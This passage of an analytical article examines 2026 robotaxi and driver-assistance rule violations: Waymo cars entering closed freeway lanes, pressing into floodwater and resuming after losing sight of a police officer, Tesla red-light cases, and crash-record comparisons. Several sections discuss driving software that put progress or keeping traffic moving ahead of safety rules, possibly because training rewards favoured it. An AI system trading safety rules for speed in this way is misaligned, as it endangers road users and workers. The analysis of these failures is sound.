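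The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November, but the recall accounts describe three entries on 9 November. These may be the same event, misdated in one source, or two events that each involved three cars. Adding the DMV's three cars to the recall's 11 could count some cars twice.

Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). This was its second such halt of 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the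 interim. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

A freeway ban narrows the operational design domain instead of repairing the planner. It keeps the car out of closed freeway lanes even if nobody has found the cause of the failure. But it does not make the car better at recognising cones or police instructions, which also occur on city streets.

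### Slowing for floodwater without stopping

In the freeway cases, it is often unclear whether the car recognised the danger, but the evidence is clearer in Waymo's flood recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars.

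Slowing is a sensible first response to uncertainty about the water's depth. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 10 metres from 20 mph. The lower speed also gives the car more time to examine the water, perhaps by watching another vehicle drive through it. If the depth is still unclear when the car is 10 metres away, it has to stop. If losing control in deep water is 99 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, stopping is better whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1 percent.

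A planner can fail to take this last step if it treats water only as a reason to drive more slowly. Slowing down works for a puddle, where the danger falls steadily as the car slows. Deep water can make a car float or stall even at low speed, so the planner needs a separate rule for when it must not enter.

Waymo does not say what aim, if any, competed with stopping for floodwater. The defect occurs only on higher-speed roads, so the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic. In that case, the flood recall would involve another conflict between safety aims. The car could also have kept moving because of a progress objective, or because its rule did not require it to stop.

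On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all affected cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Koopman urged Waymo to do the same for stopped school buses. For floods, this interim remedy depends on predicting where water will collect, which is harder than knowing where a freeway is. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it required Waymo to submit an amended report describing a final remedy, which the company was still developing.

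### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, over how its cars respond to police officers and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer and set off again when it could no longer see them.

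A planner that drives through a police officer's stop signal may still have ranked its rules correctly. Suppose an officer holds up a hand while the traffic light is green. The car stops, because an officer's instruction outranks the light. Then a truck passes between them and hides the officer for three seconds. A planner that uses only what it can detect at that moment keeps no record of the officer's instruction, so it follows the green light and drives on.

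Uber's software likewise discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier movements, and Cruise's lost track of the pedestrian under the car. In each case, the software treated missing information as though the danger had gone away. A safer planner would keep obeying an officer's instruction to stop until the officer waves the car on or the car has good evidence that the officer has left.

A car that remembers an officer's instructions may wait needlessly at a junction if the officer walks away unseen. It could then ask remote assistance whether the officer is still there. Hogan also points out that someone who is not a police officer might wave the car through a red light. An instruction to go deserves more scrutiny than an instruction to stop, which is usually safe to obey whoever gives it.

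Waymo completed a software update for this defect on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, so it has been able to keep its cars operating at ordinary junctions. It still has no final remedy for closed freeway lanes.

### Tesla's red-light and wrong-way violations

Tesla's driving software, like Waymo's, has broken traffic law on public roads. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 incident reports, a figure that BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also gives. The reports fell into two main groups: cars that ran red lights, and cars that entered oncoming lanes or turned the wrong way into a road.

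Unlike Waymo's system, Full Self-Driving requires a person to supervise it and correct its mistakes, so a violation usually means that the software erred and the driver did not prevent the violation in time. Other errors may go unreported because the driver intervened before the car broke a rule. The 58 reports are therefore not enough to calculate the software's error rate, especially without a count of the red lights and turns that the cars handled correctly.

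The red-light failures may have more than one cause. In some reports, the car's screen allegedly showed the wrong signal, which points to failed recognition. In others, the driver alleged that the car stopped but drove on before the light changed. The car may have mistaken another lane's light for its own, or its planner may have given the red light too little weight as the wait grew longer. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so its layout is a more likely explanation for them than a general preference for saving time.

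Tesla's end-to-end design makes it harder to find out why a car ran a red light, because there may be no separate record showing that the perception system detected the light and the planner proceeded anyway. The driver's display is useful evidence, but the driving decision may depend on information it doesn't show. Investigators can learn more by replaying the recorded scene with the light changed, the next lane's signal hidden or the wait made longer, and checking which of these changes alters the car's decision.

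NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which it decides whether the evidence justifies a more detailed engineering analysis. Opening one does not establish a defect. Drivers and others reported violations, but their reports do not show that a progress objective caused them. The case differs in this way from Tesla's rolling-stop recall, in which the company had deliberately programmed the car to break the rule.

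### Sorting the failures by cause

The table lists the cases in which a car broke a safety or traffic rule on public roads. "None named" means the company did not identify a competing aim, though one may have existed.

| Cause | Case | Rule | Competing aim | Did the car recognise that the rule applied? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority; later, wrong human advice | Waymo, school buses | Wait while the bus's signals are active | Clearing the way for priority vehicles | At least partly in the recalled behaviour; unclear in some other cases | Waiting given priority; NHTSA is reviewing whether this was adequate |
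| Wrong priority | Tesla, rolling stops | Stop fully at a stop sign | Saving time | Yes | Feature disabled |
| Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Waymo, Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | Stay out of closed lanes | Avoiding other freeway hazards | Unclear for each car | June software update |
| Failed recognition | Waymo, Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | Obey ramp closure signs | None named | No | Better closure information, then the June update |
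| Failed recognition, perhaps with wrong priority | Waymo, freeways, October and November 2026 | Stay out of closed lanes | None named | Not properly | Freeway driving suspended; final remedy pending |
| Probably failed recognition | Waymo, police traffic break | Stay behind the police | Possibly progress | Unknown | Freeway driving suspended |
| Failed recognition after losing sight of the officer | Waymo, hand signals | Stay stopped until released | None named | At first | Software update |
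| Failed recognition | Cruise, pedestrian dragging | Do not move with someone under the car | Clearing the lane | No | Software recall |
| Uncertain, probably mixed | Tesla, red lights and wrong-way driving | Obey signals and keep to the correct side | Unknown | Reports differ | NHTSA opened an investigation |
| Too weak a response | Waymo, floodwater | Do not enter water that may be too deep | None named | Yes | Driving restricted near flood risks; final remedy required |
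| Late recognition and too weak a response | Uber, Tempe | Brake for a pedestrian | Avoiding false alarms | Too late | One-second pause removed |

The rolling stops and the recalled school bus behaviour are the only clear cases in which software put saving time or keeping traffic moving ahead of a rule it had at least partly recognised. The rolling stops came from a feature with written conditions, and Waymo has not said whether its software learned to clear the way in the school bus case. Neither case is therefore a confirmed example of a policy learning to break a rule because its training reward favoured progress.

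This does not mean that such learning is rare. Companies rarely publish their rewards or the internal records that would reveal it, and a recall report has to describe the defect but not how training produced it. The count also depends on which failures regulators and drivers notice. A car that passes a school bus in front of a camera is more likely to appear in the table than one that rolls through a stop sign on an empty street.

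These failures need different fixes because their causes differ. Tesla programmed its cars to make rolling stops, so better recognition would not have prevented them. In Waymo's flood case, the car had already detected the danger but needed to respond more strongly. Treating all of these failures as perception errors, or all of them as reward errors, will leave some unfixed.

### Rule violations and the crash record

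Waymo's strongest reply to these failures is its crash record. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* describes an earlier analysis that found 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 170.7 million miles.

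These are Waymo's own analyses, and they depend on how well the company matched the human drivers to the roads and conditions in which its cars operate. But the difference is large enough that modest errors in the comparison would not erase it. If the result is roughly right, replacing robotaxi trips with human-driven trips would lead to more injuries, which a list of violations leaves out.

The crash record also omits failures that did not cause a collision, including the 13 freeway entries in spring and the 11 in autumn. The lack of collisions in these 24 entries is weak evidence that driving through a construction zone is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the true chance of a collision could be as high as about 12 percent per entry, at 95 percent confidence. Many happened on the same day and were probably not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

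Knutsson also notes that Waymo's safety dashboard focuses on surface streets. A low crash rate there does not show that the cars are safe beside a freeway work crew, where speeds are higher and people may be standing a few metres from traffic. Even 270 million miles provide limited evidence about the rarest outcomes, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would have only about three over that distance.

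Violation counts alone don't show how often cars fail or how serious each failure is. The June recall report lists 13 times Waymo's cars entered freeway closures but not how many closures they avoided, so it gives no failure rate. It also doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too. And a count gives the same weight to a car that briefly crosses an empty coned lane and one that speeds past workers.

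The crash record is therefore relevant to whether robotaxis should be on city streets at all, and violations per encounter to whether they can handle a particular situation there or on a freeway. California's restriction reflects this difference. Waymo's cars may still carry passengers on city streets, but they have to stay off freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem with closed lanes.
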